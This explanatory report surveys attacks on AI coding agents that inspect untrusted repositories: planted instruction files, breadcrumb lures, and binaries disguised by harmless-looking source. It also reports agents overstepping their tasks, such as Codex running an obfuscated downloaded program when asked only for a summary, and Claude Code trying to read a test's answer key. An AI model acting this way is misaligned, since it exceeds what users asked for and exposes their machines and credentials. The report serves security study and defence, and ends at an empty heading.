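# Attacks on AI agents that inspect untrusted code and files

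## Why agents that inspect untrusted files are targets

An AI agent that inspects untrusted files is a language model with tools that reads material from an unknown or hostile source and reports what it does. Security teams use such agents to study malware, the logs of a break-in or a suspect software package. Developers use them to explain or test a repository (a software project's folder of code and documents) before relying on it. An artifact is any file or collection of files that someone gives an agent to inspect. A stranger who expects an agent to read an artifact can write it to mislead the agent, which may then run the stranger's code or wrongly report that the code is harmless.

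Few analysis agents, which judge whether an artifact is harmful or explain what it does, are specialised security products. They are often ordinary coding agents given an unusual request. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, tracks 53 projects that build AI agents, 28 of which are coding agents. Coding agents also account for most of the new attack data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

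### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and use the network on a user's computer. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its tools, permissions and approval rules. Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness with a Claude model inside it, and OpenAI's Codex has the same structure.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that every such agent repeats. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The cycle stops when the model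 returns a final answer. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

Whatever the agent reads becomes part of the model's input. When it opens a README, the text file that introduces most repositories, the file's text joins the user's request in the prompt. The model chooses its next command based on the whole prompt, so whoever wrote the README can influence that choice.

An agent's commands run with the user's privileges unless something outside the model restricts them. A coding agent on a developer's machine can use "any command you could run", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness may ask the user or a second model to approve a command before it runs, but Anthropic warns that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security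 agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Opening suspected malware on a laptop in everyday use seems unlikely to meet that standard.

### Responders and developers

People still use agents to inspect untrusted files because it works quite well. In *Threat hunting to detection engineering*, Botelho (2026), of the security company LimaCharlie, tested whether Claude Code could take over the first look at a suspect file. He gave it a live malware sample inside a container, which is partly isolated from the rest of the machine. The agent found suitable tools on the system without guidance, extracted the network addresses the malware used and correctly called the file malicious. Suspecting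 that it might be guessing from context, Botelho mixed live samples with harmless programs, some of them deliberately obscure, and had the files renamed. The agent still sorted them correctly, though on its first attempt it tried to use the answer key, which he then moved out of reach. The test, reported on a vendor's blog, covered only a handful of files, and nobody had built any of them to fool a language model.

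Responders also turn to agents because of the volume of material they have to examine. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had to reconstruct an intrusion carried out by an autonomous AI system. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions and finished in hours what would usually take days. Part of the work was separating real damage from decoy activity. A log like this is an artifact too, because the attacker's actions generate its entries and some of those actions may be meant only to mislead its readers. The commercial models the company tried first blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish a responder submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on its own servers,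 which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company.

Developers often encounter hostile code through a job offer. Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes attackers who pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency trading firms or AI companies and have candidates download and run a package as part of the interview. In a campaign that Trend Micro followed, the fake assessment asked the candidate to review a repository or run it, and the malware then spread through the victim's own repositories like a worm. A busy candidate might pass a request to "review" code on to an agent.

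Roman Imankulov's *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* describes one such approach that failed. A supposed recruiter asked him to look into a problem with an outdated component. He found the request odd, so he copied the repository to a rented server and had a coding agent analyse it without letting it change anything, according to The Register's *Python dev saved from disaster by intuition and AI*. The attacker had disguised the backdoor as sloppy beginner's code, but the agent flagged it in seconds, faster than Imankulov's own reading. He adds that on a more tired or rushed day he could easily have installed the package before thinking. His precautions contributed a good deal to the outcome, since the server held little worth stealing and he already suspected what the agent would find.

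### The developer who used Codex as a responder

*Codex Red* is a two-part account by Huntress, a company that monitors customers' computers for intrusions. It reconstructs what happened in March and April 2026 on the Linux machine of a developer who was building two web applications with Codex. On March 19 the developer complained to the agent that the fans were very loud. The cause was a cryptominer, a program that uses someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency. It had been running since the machine started. Codex suggested limiting the speed of the processor. This quieted the fans and the developer declared the matter resolved, but the miner kept running.

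A few hours later the developer installed Huntress's monitoring software, and its analysts found at least two separate attackers on the machine. The developer kept using Codex for security audits and clean-up. Codex killed a miner, removed scheduled jobs and made useful changes to harden the system, but the second part of Huntress's *Codex Red* also lists what Codex missed. The attackers had set up eight different mechanisms for returning after a clean-up. They copied out 15 categories of sensitive data, including login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens. One of the developer's applications, itself written with AI, ran versions of the web frameworks React and Next.js with a known, unpatched critical flaw. On April 16, after the developer's machine had been rebuilt, one of the attackers returned by a route consistent with that flaw.

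Huntress gives three reasons why Codex missed parts of the attack. Codex saw the machine's state only when it ran a command, and the credentials were stolen between commands. It also had no administrator rights, so it probably could not inspect several of the places where the attackers had hidden ways to get back in. Finally, while Codex was removing one attacker's miner, another attacker's installer was adding new footholds in places Codex never checked.

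The agent also made the human responders' work harder. It ran long one-liners that chained several operations and suppressed error messages, and these looked enough like an intruder's reconnaissance to set off Huntress's alarms. To tell the agent's commands from an attacker's, analysts had to read the developer's chat logs with Codex and match timestamps, on a machine where an attacker had wiped more than 40 log files. Huntress graded the agent's performance "C+". The company sells human-supervised monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI cannot replace human analysts, but the reinfection and the list of stolen data do not depend on its judgment of the agent.

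Nothing in the account suggests that the attackers knew about Codex or wrote anything for it to read. The agent fell short against ordinary malware that was disguised only to fool people and scanners. One miner had the name of a standard Linux service, and a malicious scheduled job was made to look like a system update. Codex was working with the developer's own account on a machine that held many keys, and the attackers had chosen the names of the malicious programs and jobs there. An attacker who did write text for the agent would start with the same advantages.

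### Why text in a file can act as an instruction

Attackers who write text aimed at an agent usually use indirect prompt injection. They plant the text in material the agent reads, to make it act against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. Without any access to the recruiter's system, a candidate can hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application.

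SQL injection is an older problem that looks the same. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database executes them as if they came from the website. Engineers can prevent this completely by sending the query and the user's input to the database separately. The database engine then never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. This works because databases handle commands and data differently.

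A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text, and predicts the next one. The harness can label parts of that sequence. Bolin explains that in Codex, each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System and developer messages rank above user messages, and tool output has its own type. Developers also train models to give instructions priority over text in the data that resembles instructions. David C regards all such measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not contain, and he thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete cure. His argument about the architecture establishes that no hard barrier exists, but only experiments can show how often attacks get through.

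The problem is worse for an agent that inspects code than for, say, an assistant that sorts e-mail. Repositories are full of instructions, such as how to install the project, which script to run first and what to do when a test fails, whereas instructions to the reader would be out of place in most CVs. An agent often has to follow some of the instructions in a repository to do its job. Anthropic gives the example of a README with unusual instructions, which Claude Code might incorporate into its actions in ways the operator did not anticipate.

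### What the attacker controls and wants

The threat model assumes that the attacker controls only the artifact and any server it points to. The attacker has not already compromised the model, the harness or the user's computer. The user makes an innocent request, such as asking the agent to explain a project, check it for malware or run its tests. These assumptions exclude users who want the agent to do harm. They also exclude most of the Huntress case, where the intruders were running programs on the machine before anyone asked Codex about it.

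An attacker who controls the artifact can still steer an agent through many kinds of files besides source code. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) sort these files by effect. Some run commands when a developer opens or builds the project, while others instruct the agent, connect it to outside services or extend the editor it works in. Many are correctly formatted plain text, and conventional antivirus scanners, which look for known malicious patterns, often find nothing in them. One agent instruction file that the researchers examined directed the agent to send the user's credentials to an outside address under the pretext of maintenance. It had circulated for nearly two months without being detected.

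An attacker with that control can pursue two aims. One is to get code to run. The result is a compromise if the code can access something the user wanted to protect, such as credentials, private files or an internal network. Code that runs in a sealed machine containing nothing of value does not count, even if the agent was fooled. Security researchers call the underlying pattern a "confused deputy", in which a party with few privileges gets a trusted one to act on its behalf. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. Under that rule, an agent inspecting a stranger's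 repository should have only a stranger's privileges, but an agent on a developer's laptop has, by default, close to the developer's own.

The other aim is to corrupt the verdict. In a verdict attack, the artifact makes the agent misjudge it or stop analysing it, and no code needs to run. Restricting the agent's privileges does little against this, because the harm comes from the false report, which leads a responder to close the case or a scanner to let a package through. Achieving one aim can also help achieve the other. If the agent had cleared Imankulov's repository, his next step would have been to install it himself, with his own privileges.

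### Reading code and running it

Malware analysts distinguish static analysis, which is studying code without running it, from dynamic analysis, which is running it and watching what it does. An agent doing static analysis still runs commands, as in Botelho's test, but it chooses them itself and uses them to open, search or decode the artifact without running the artifact's code. Static analysis is therefore safer, and if it were always enough, an agent would never need to execute anything it was inspecting.

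Static analysis, which examines code without running it, does not always suffice. Botelho describes what Claude Code did for him as basic static analysis and says that plenty of methods of obfuscation, or deliberately scrambling code, would get a program past it. Elastic, a security software company, found static detection often unreliable against Linux rootkits, which are malware that hides inside the operating system, even when samples differed only trivially from known ones. That result is about conventional scanners, and a model that reads code for meaning may do better against small changes, but it cannot analyse code that is missing from the files it is given. In June 2026, attackers tampered with over 1,500 packages in the Arch User Repository, a community collection of Linux software. Tarot Wake, writing for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that the applications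 themselves were clean and the build scripts pulled in the malware as an extra component. A careful reader might notice the component in the script, but would have to fetch it to learn what it contained, and perhaps run it to learn what it did. Even running it might not expose the malware, because where it gained administrator rights, it installed a rootkit that hid its traces, and many standard checks would have shown a clean system.

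Responders who choose dynamic analysis know that they are about to run something hostile and can prepare a machine for it. Developers run untrusted code without noticing. When a user asks an agent to fix failing tests, the first step in Anthropic's illustration of the agent loop is to run the test suite. This is routine in a familiar project, but in a stranger's repository it executes the stranger's code on the machine where the developer keeps everything else.

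## Lures that lead an agent step by step to run code

A developer who asks an agent to get a new project running is in effect asking it to run whatever the setup requires. An attacker can exploit this without requesting anything that looks improper. If the setup fails and the fix is obvious, the agent will probably apply the fix, which does whatever the attacker chose.

In a lure, the attacker arranges clues, errors or unfinished tasks so that running code looks like the agent's own next step. In a breadcrumb lure, each clue leads to the next until the agent runs the attacker's code. An injected command instead tells the agent outright to do something, whether or not the user's task calls for it, such as a sentence hidden in a CV that orders a model to approve the candidate.

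Honest READMEs are full of imperatives too, so grammar does not distinguish their instructions from planted ones. A better test is whether the text would still push the agent towards the same act if the user had asked for something else. Installation steps matter only when the user wants the software installed, but a planted order to send away credentials applies just as much when the agent is correcting a typo.

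### From extra reading to running code

*pwning sonnet with data science* gives the most direct comparison of commands and lures. It reports experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models. The user asked the agent to fetch five news articles, write a research report on them and submit it for editorial review. The experimenter controlled the server that supplied the articles and had left a file of made-up credentials in the agent's working folder. A run counted as a breach if the credentials reached the server.

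The experimenter first planted commands in articles that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to read, and these failed. The agent flagged them in all five runs where they grew more explicit from one article to the next, and in all five where they took the form of a plea from a "trapped AI". The experimenter then replaced the commands with notices that the article continued on another page. The agent followed these notices in all five runs and flagged nothing as suspicious, making 29 fetches on average where the task needed five. It began to depart from its task at the first notice, when it started looking for pages that had never been part of the article it was asked to read. No data left the machine in any run.

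The write-up's explanation is that the agent resists text that replaces its task (substitution) but not text that extends it (continuation). Another condition supports this explanation. When the articles linked to other websites, including well-known news agencies, the agent followed none of the links in five runs. Five runs per condition is a small number, but if the two kinds of link had the same effect, a split of five to none would occur less than 1% of the time.

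The study's headline measure, "width", is less informative than the average number of fetches. The study scores each run on several dimensions, such as whether the agent refused, and adds up the variances of those scores to get the width. The width was zero for the planted commands and 42.6 for the page notices. A yes-or-no score can add only about 0.25 to that sum, so nearly all of the 42.6 must come from counts such as the number of fetches. Width also measures how much the runs differed from each other, not how far the agent strayed, so an agent that made exactly 29 fetches every time would add nothing to it.

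These notices did not lead to a harmful request, so they were not a complete breadcrumb lure. When the experimenter placed a request to download and run a program later in the trail, the agent refused in all five runs and followed fewer of the page notices. The write-up concludes that a harmful ending stops the lure from working, but two other demonstrations show that this is not always true.

*YOLO is Russian Roulette* describes trials of Codex with GPT-5.5 and GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.8 on repositories made to look like puzzles from a hacking competition. Both agents were in "YOLO mode", in which the harness runs commands without asking the user. The user asked only for a summary of the repository, but each agent started solving the puzzle, followed its clues to a server outside the repository, and ran a program downloaded from there. Codex did so in nine of ten sessions. The program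 Codex ran only opened a calculator, but it could have done anything the user's account allowed.

Codex went beyond its task almost at once. A summary requires only reading, so Codex could have reported that the repository held a puzzle and stopped. Instead, it called the README "intentionally a puzzle, not a conventional project description" and announced that it would follow the decoding instructions. Later, in the session that the write-up follows most closely, Codex said it would inspect the downloaded program before running it, found the code scrambled, and ran it anyway.

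The puzzle combined a lure with a mild command, though. One sentence in the README urged the reader to solve the puzzle instead of merely describing it, which counts as a command because it contradicts a request for a summary. The experimenter suspects that this sentence helped trigger the behaviour but reports no trials without it, so it is unclear how far the puzzle alone would have drawn the agents in.

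In the third case, the attacker did not need to contradict the user. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a repository for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security research group. Every file in it would pass a review. The user gave Claude Code the link and asked it to get the project running. The software would not start without a setup step, which is common in legitimate software, and Claude Code ran the step given in the error message. That step brought in hostile code from outside the repository and gave the attacker interactive control of the machine with the user's privileges, including access to any keys and tokens in the environment.

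The agent drifted when it reached the error message, but this would hardly seem like drift to the user, since installing the project and repairing a failed installation both fall within the request. Hall and Engelbrecht write that the agent "decided to fix an error." They do not report how many times they tried the attack or which model they used, so their demonstration shows that such a lure can lead to a compromise, but not how reliably.

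The harmful ending made the lure fail against Sonnet but not in these two cases, probably because Sonnet could read the suspicious request as text. Codex had a program it could not readily interpret, and Claude Code never saw the hostile code before it ran. However, the models and harnesses also differed, and nobody has tested the three set-ups against the same agent.

### A planted instruction file

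A real attack from October 2026 at first looks like a lure. In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, Forever Security, which monitors customers' computers, describes stopping a coding agent that was about to install a known malicious package. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers put files with this name in their projects to give agents standing guidance, such as which tools to use, and Codex reads them on startup.

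*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* describes a 13-kilobyte file that the attacker had disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, the attacker presented the installation of a package as tool setup to complete before the user's task. Like a lure, this framing makes the installation seem part of the job. But it is a direct command, because the agent did not come across a problem that the package would solve. The attacker put the command in a file that agents treat as guidance, and it would apply even if the user had asked for a spelling check.

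The case also shows that the distinction between continuation and substitution, though useful for Sonnet, is different from the distinction between lures and commands. The attacker gave a command, but it only added a preliminary step to the user's task and left the rest unchanged.

Forever Security ran the customer's file in an isolated machine, and Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, had rejected every plain command it found in a news article. The models may explain part of the gap, but the text's location probably matters more. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared injection points for a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 and found that instruction channels generally steered it more strongly than content it encountered in its environment. An instruction file that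 the harness loads on startup has much the same advantage.

Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, lists the origin of the file in the customer's folder as undetermined. Forever Security showed that a web page can save such a file there without a click, and about half of its customers run coding agents in that folder. The file and the blocked installation were observed in a real incident, but the route through a website is a laboratory result. The company also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous to the design, because a harness could ask the user before obeying instructions in a folder that any website can write to.

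### Where a lure fits in the seven-component model

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, proposes a common vocabulary for describing such attacks. He argues that analysts still record prompt injections as strings of text, although they describe other exploits by their parts. His model has seven parts. Five belong to the planted material, and the other two, the delivery vector and the return channel, describe how that material reaches the agent and how results get out. McHugh does not apply the model to either of the cases below, but both can be classified using his rules.

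| Component | What it covers | 0DIN's repository | The file Forever Security found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Harmless-looking content that transports the attack | A normal project with setup notes | Engineering guidelines |
| Delivery vector | How the material reaches the model | Indirect, through files the agent reads | Indirect, through a file the agent reads on startup |
| Concealment | Hiding or transforming the attack so that people or filters miss it | Hostile code stays outside the repository | None reported |
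| Context-break | Text that ends the trusted instructions and begins new ones | None | None |
| Privilege escalation | Overcoming the model's refusals, or misusing permissions it already has | Misuse of existing permissions | Misuse of existing permissions |
| Payload | The instruction that carries out the attacker's aim | Disputable | Install the malicious package |
| Return channel | How results reach the attacker | A connection to the attacker's server | Depends on the package |

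The planted file fits without trouble. It needs no context-break, because the agent already treats the file as a source of instructions.

It is hard to identify a payload in this lure. McHugh defines the payload as the instruction that executes, and he tells analysts to apply the label to any fragment that states an objective. The only relevant instruction Claude Code read in 0DIN's repository was to run a setup step, and an honest project could contain the same words. No fragment states a hostile objective. The hostile code does, in a sense, but it arrives later and the computer executes it without the model ever interpreting it. On this reading, the whole lure is carrier and the payload field is empty, although McHugh lists a payload as usually required in every class of attack he covers.

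McHugh also holds that labels should follow the attacker's intent, not the surface wording. On that principle the setup step is a payload after all, because the attacker wanted the agent to run it. The model can also record a trail of clues, since it allows ordered lists of goals and treats attacks over several turns as linked records. This second reading is more useful for writing up an incident, but an analyst can assign the label only after finding out what the setup step did, since the same sentence in a legitimate repository is not a payload. McHugh may not see this as a flaw, since he intends the model for classifying attacks and says it is not a guide to building defences.

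The page notices in the Sonnet study are even harder to classify. Their only hostile purpose was to make the agent read more, so they have a payload only if wasted work counts as denial of service, one of McHugh's payload classes.

### Whether a lure is prompt injection

Security writers disagree about whether an attack is prompt injection if the agent never obeys a hostile instruction. The disagreement surfaced in August 2026, when Willison (2026) wrote about security researcher Johann Rehberger's attack, which got Claude Code to run hostile code despite its approval classifier. A commenter named hyperpape objected on the discussion site Lobste.rs that this was not classic prompt injection because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack", meaning that the exploit results from the agent's surroundings.

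Common definitions of prompt injection support hyperpape's view. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party misleading the model "by injecting malicious instructions into the conversation context". Three weeks before the exchange, Willison had himself described prompt injection as someone smuggling malicious instructions to an agent. 0DIN's repository does not fit these definitions well. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* attributes the attack to hidden "indirect prompts" but also reports that the repository contains no malicious instructions.

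Hall and Engelbrecht nonetheless call their attack indirect prompt injection, with some justification, since the agent read text written by an attacker and then did something its user would not have wanted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a practical reason for keeping the category wide. The most effective attacks the company now sees resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. OpenAI chose not to treat these attacks as a separate class because the remedy is the same: limiting the damage a misled agent can do. However, its example is an e-mail that explicitly instructs the agent to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside service. Because that e-mail contains a command, though a well-disguised one, the example doesn't settle whether a lure without a command is also prompt injection.

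Others have created new categories. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE, has a separate entry called *AI Agent Clickbait* for deceptive web content that leads an agent to click, copy code or visit a page. The entry covers agents that browse or operate a computer's screen, and it includes "prompt-like language" among the possible bait, so it overlaps with prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *When Information Becomes the Attack Surface* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind use the broader term "AI agent traps", which they divide into six kinds.

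A formal definition makes the disagreement easier to pin down. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide the model's input into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. Trusted data is what the tools themselves generate, such as the sender's address on an e-mail, and untrusted data is what outsiders can write, such as the body. (The paper writes the two kinds of data as *D* with subscripts.) The attacker adds material *A* to the untrusted data. In instruction injection, the model then behaves almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

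LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

In what they call agent data injection, it behaves as if *A* were trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

Choi and colleagues count both as indirect prompt injection, so their category includes attacks in which the agent follows no instructions from the attacker. An agent that accepts a forged record still does the task its user set, but with false information.

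A pure lure need not satisfy either equation. Claude Code could have correctly classified 0DIN's setup notes as text from a stranger's repository and still have run the setup step because the user wanted a working project. The attack is closer to data injection, since the error message was taken for an accurate report of a fault. But the message did come from the program that appeared to produce it. The model trusted a source it should not have, without mistaking one kind of input for another.

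The answer therefore depends on whether the definition is based on how the attack works or on the attacker's aim. If it is based on the aim, 0DIN's lure qualifies, because the attacker wrote the notes and the error message to turn the agent against its user. An attack in which no planted text influences the model's choice does not qualify, and "confused environment attack" is a reasonable name for it. The narrow definition is useful because it identifies a specific failure that developers can train a model to avoid. But it becomes misleading when readers assume that a model that avoids this failure is protected against everything an attacker might write.

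Test results can mislead users about these lures. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts at indirect prompt injection succeeded against its newest models in July 2026. Willison welcomed the result but asked for independent confirmation. He was worried about a package whose testing instructions send the agent to a second package that steals data, and he could not see how an approval classifier would stop this attack. To judge whether the result applies to it, a user would need to know whether any of the test scenarios resembled it.

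### Filters that search for instructions

Some developers place a filter in front of the agent, usually a smaller model that reads incoming material and blocks anything resembling an injected instruction. Choi and colleagues tested one, Llama Prompt Guard 2, on an agent running GPT-5.2 in simulated office tasks. It detected 326 of 935 instruction attacks and none of 108 data attacks. Instruction attacks succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time without the filter, because the model already resisted them, so nearly all of those the filter caught would have failed anyway. Data attacks succeeded 49.1 per cent of the time without the filter and 50 per cent with it.

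A lure should be at least as hard to catch this way as those data attacks, because setup notes belong in a repository, whereas a forged record is out of place in the body of an e-mail. A filter that blocked any text leading an agent to run a command would block almost every README. OpenAI compares spotting these mature attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Another approach is to check the agent's actions against the user's request, which helps with some lures more than others. In the same experiments, a second model judged whether each action fitted the request, and it allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks because the agent was still doing the user's task. 0DIN's lure would benefit from the same weakness, since running a setup step fits a request to get a project running. The puzzle repositories should be easier to catch, because writing a summary doesn't normally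 require downloading and running a program.

In the Downloads case, there was at least an instruction for a filter to find, but it was in a file whose whole purpose is to hold instructions. Forever Security's software stopped the attack by checking the agent's action and recognising the package as malicious. This kind of check works only if someone has already identified the package, and the campaign behind this one had gone largely unnoticed for about two years.

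Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a setup command will do before it runs, including the contents of any script it calls and anything that script fetches. A person or a model could then read the hostile code, though they might misread it. In 0DIN's demonstration, the attacker could also replace the fetched code at any time without changing the repository.

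## How inspection can wrongly clear hostile code

Hall and Engelbrecht's proposal relies on inspection, the gathering of evidence that code is safe to run. An agent inspects code when it opens a script, decodes a scrambled passage or searches a program for network addresses. If it finds nothing wrong and goes on to run the code, its reasoning has roughly this form:

1. I have read the code.
2. What I read is what will run.
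3. What I read is harmless.
4. So running it is safe.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "harmless" means harmless on this machine, with the files, keys and network access the code will have there. But an attacker needs to make only one premise false, and can choose the one the agent is least likely to check.

How much a clean inspection is worth depends on how often hostile code would pass it too. When an inspection finds nothing wrong, the odds that the code is safe are multiplied by

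P(nothing found | safe) / P(nothing found | hostile)

If nearly all safe code passes inspection and only one hostile artifact in fifty does, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is safe by about fifty. If hostile code passes as often as safe code, a pass leaves those odds unchanged, however carefully the agent read the code. An attacker who can predict where an agent will look can bring the pass rate for hostile code closer to the rate for safe code.

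### Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf, describes an attack on agents doing a security review. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks* that the institute, which studies AI policy, published the attack on 8 July 2026 under the name Friendly Fire.

Milanov and Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library for looking up map coordinates. The altered documentation recommended a security checker included with the library. Running the checker started a compiled program that contained the attacker's code. Compiled programs consist of machine instructions, which are much harder to read than source code. The library also included harmless source code that appeared to be the source for this program but was not.

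The user then asked the agent to test the library's security. The researchers tried Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5, all on Linux and without special configuration. Each agent found the checker, examined it and the program, judged them safe and ran the attacker's code on the host machine. The approval classifiers switched on in both harnesses did not prevent this.

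The source code the agents read was harmless, but they wrongly assumed that it described the program. Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the official geopy, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source. Both ran the program anyway, even though Opus's inspection had turned up evidence that the code it read was not the code that would run.

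The wording of the request may have helped the attack. Milanov and Khlaaf present it as a review of untrusted code, but "security testing" often involves running tools, so an agent could reasonably see running a bundled checker as part of the job. A request to read the code without running anything would have been a harder test of the attack. The brief also includes no comparison without the misleading source code, so it is hard to say how much that code contributed.

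The researchers also give no success rate, writing only that they repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success". This shows that four widely used models can fail in this way, but not how often they do.

Milanov and Khlaaf informed Anthropic and OpenAI, although the attack falls outside both companies' disclosure policies. Neither company had answered a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that no patch was pending and that there was no known use of the attack against real victims. The public copy of the demonstration omits the harmful part.

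The institute advises against giving untrusted data to any agent that can run arbitrary code. It believes that better models cannot remove the flaw because language models do not reliably separate data from instructions. That may be true of prompt injection in general, but in the runs where Opus 4.8 saw the mismatch, it needed only a rule against running an untrusted program that evidently does not match its supposed source code. That rule would not help in the runs where the model saw no mismatch, which call for a check that does not depend on the model noticing one.

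### Source code for a different program

Praetorian, a company that tests its clients' security by attacking their systems with permission, got past a more careful agent in a similar way. The target was a desktop application in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked in a sandbox and managed records on an outside platform. The testers had another Claude model exchange hundreds of messages with the agent to learn what it would and would not do.

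Khael Kugler, who wrote up the test, says the agent at first "blocked everything we threw at it". It either decoded scrambled scripts and rejected them or refused to run them because it could not verify that they were safe. When the testers supplied a script that ran other files, the agent inspected those files too. They tried to build trust with a harmless script and then swap in a hostile one, but the agent reread the file before every run.

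Kugler inferred from these failures that the agent would run only code it understood and thought harmless. The testers then supplied a hostile program with source code for a different, very simple one. The agent read the source code, saw nothing wrong and ran the hostile program, which gave the testers control of the sandbox. The sandbox held the application's system prompts, tool definitions and business logic, so this counts as a compromise even though the attack stayed inside it.

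The agent's policy of rereading a file before each run guards against changes to the file in between, but it doesn't help when the agent reads the wrong file both times. Kugler's explanation is that models often trust the surrounding information when direct inspection is too difficult, and this program was too large for the agent to analyse easily. The test was a single engagement with no count of attempts. The attackers were the agent's own users, so they had more room to experiment than a stranger who can only publish a repository.

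*PyCache Trap* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for this kind of mismatch from tests of seven scanners for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that adds an ability to an agent, and a scanner is supposed to vet it before installation. Python often saves a compiled copy of a source file and may run that copy instead of compiling the source again. The researchers altered 100 skills so that the visible source was harmless but the compiled copy did something else.

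The scanners passed between 94 and 100 per cent of the altered skills. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, who could reword a skill's description and submit up to five versions. But no scanner identified the hidden behaviour in any version. The few warnings concerned the description or the mere presence of a compiled copy.

The same scanners passed 97 to 99 per cent of clean skills, so a clean scan was almost no evidence that a skill was free of this attack. The scanner that caught the most altered skills still passed 94 per cent of them, along with 98 per cent of clean skills, so the factor defined earlier is 0.98/0.94, or about 1.04. If one skill in a hundred had been altered, a clean result from that scanner would lower the chance that a skill was hostile from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent.

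Liao and colleagues also tested whether the hidden code would run in practice. They used each of four scanners to screen the skills before they reached Claude Code, running the MiniMax-M3 model. Depending on the scanner, 76 to 83 of the 100 skills passed the scan and then led the agent to execute the hidden code.

### Code the agent has not fully read

Agents also often run code without reading it at all. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of everyday task, for 1,920 runs in total. The attack succeeded in 45.5 per cent of runs where the user asked for the test suite and 8.6 per cent where the user asked for a bug fix.

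The researchers think that agents treat test files as infrastructure to use rather than audit. Codex also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing the project. Fixing a bug requires an agent to read code selectively, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it also makes the agent less likely to execute the poisoned file at all, so the low figure for bug fixes is not only a result of careful reading.

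An agent can wrongly clear a long file after reading only part of it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents tend to search a large file or read parts of it, and they may check less carefully as a task goes on. If an agent reads only the beginning of a file and reports that the whole file is harmless, it is assuming the rest is safe, and an attacker can put hostile code there.

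Scrambled code has a similar effect, because an agent can read every line without working out what the code does. Codex recognised that the program in the puzzle repository was scrambled and ran it anyway, whereas Praetorian's target refused scrambled scripts it could not verify. Refusing was correct because an agent that cannot interpret code has no evidence that it is harmless. Elastic found in April 2026 that obfuscation designed specifically against language models worked against Claude Opus 4.6.

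Agents struggle to inspect compiled programs even when nobody has deliberately tried to confuse them. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents with professional reverse-engineering tools could find planted backdoors without any source code. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark appeared in February, had a pass rate of 49 per cent. The figure is probably out of date because models have improved, but it helps to explain why an agent with a compiled program and some readable source beside it would prefer to read the source.

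### Code that looks harmless because of what surrounds it

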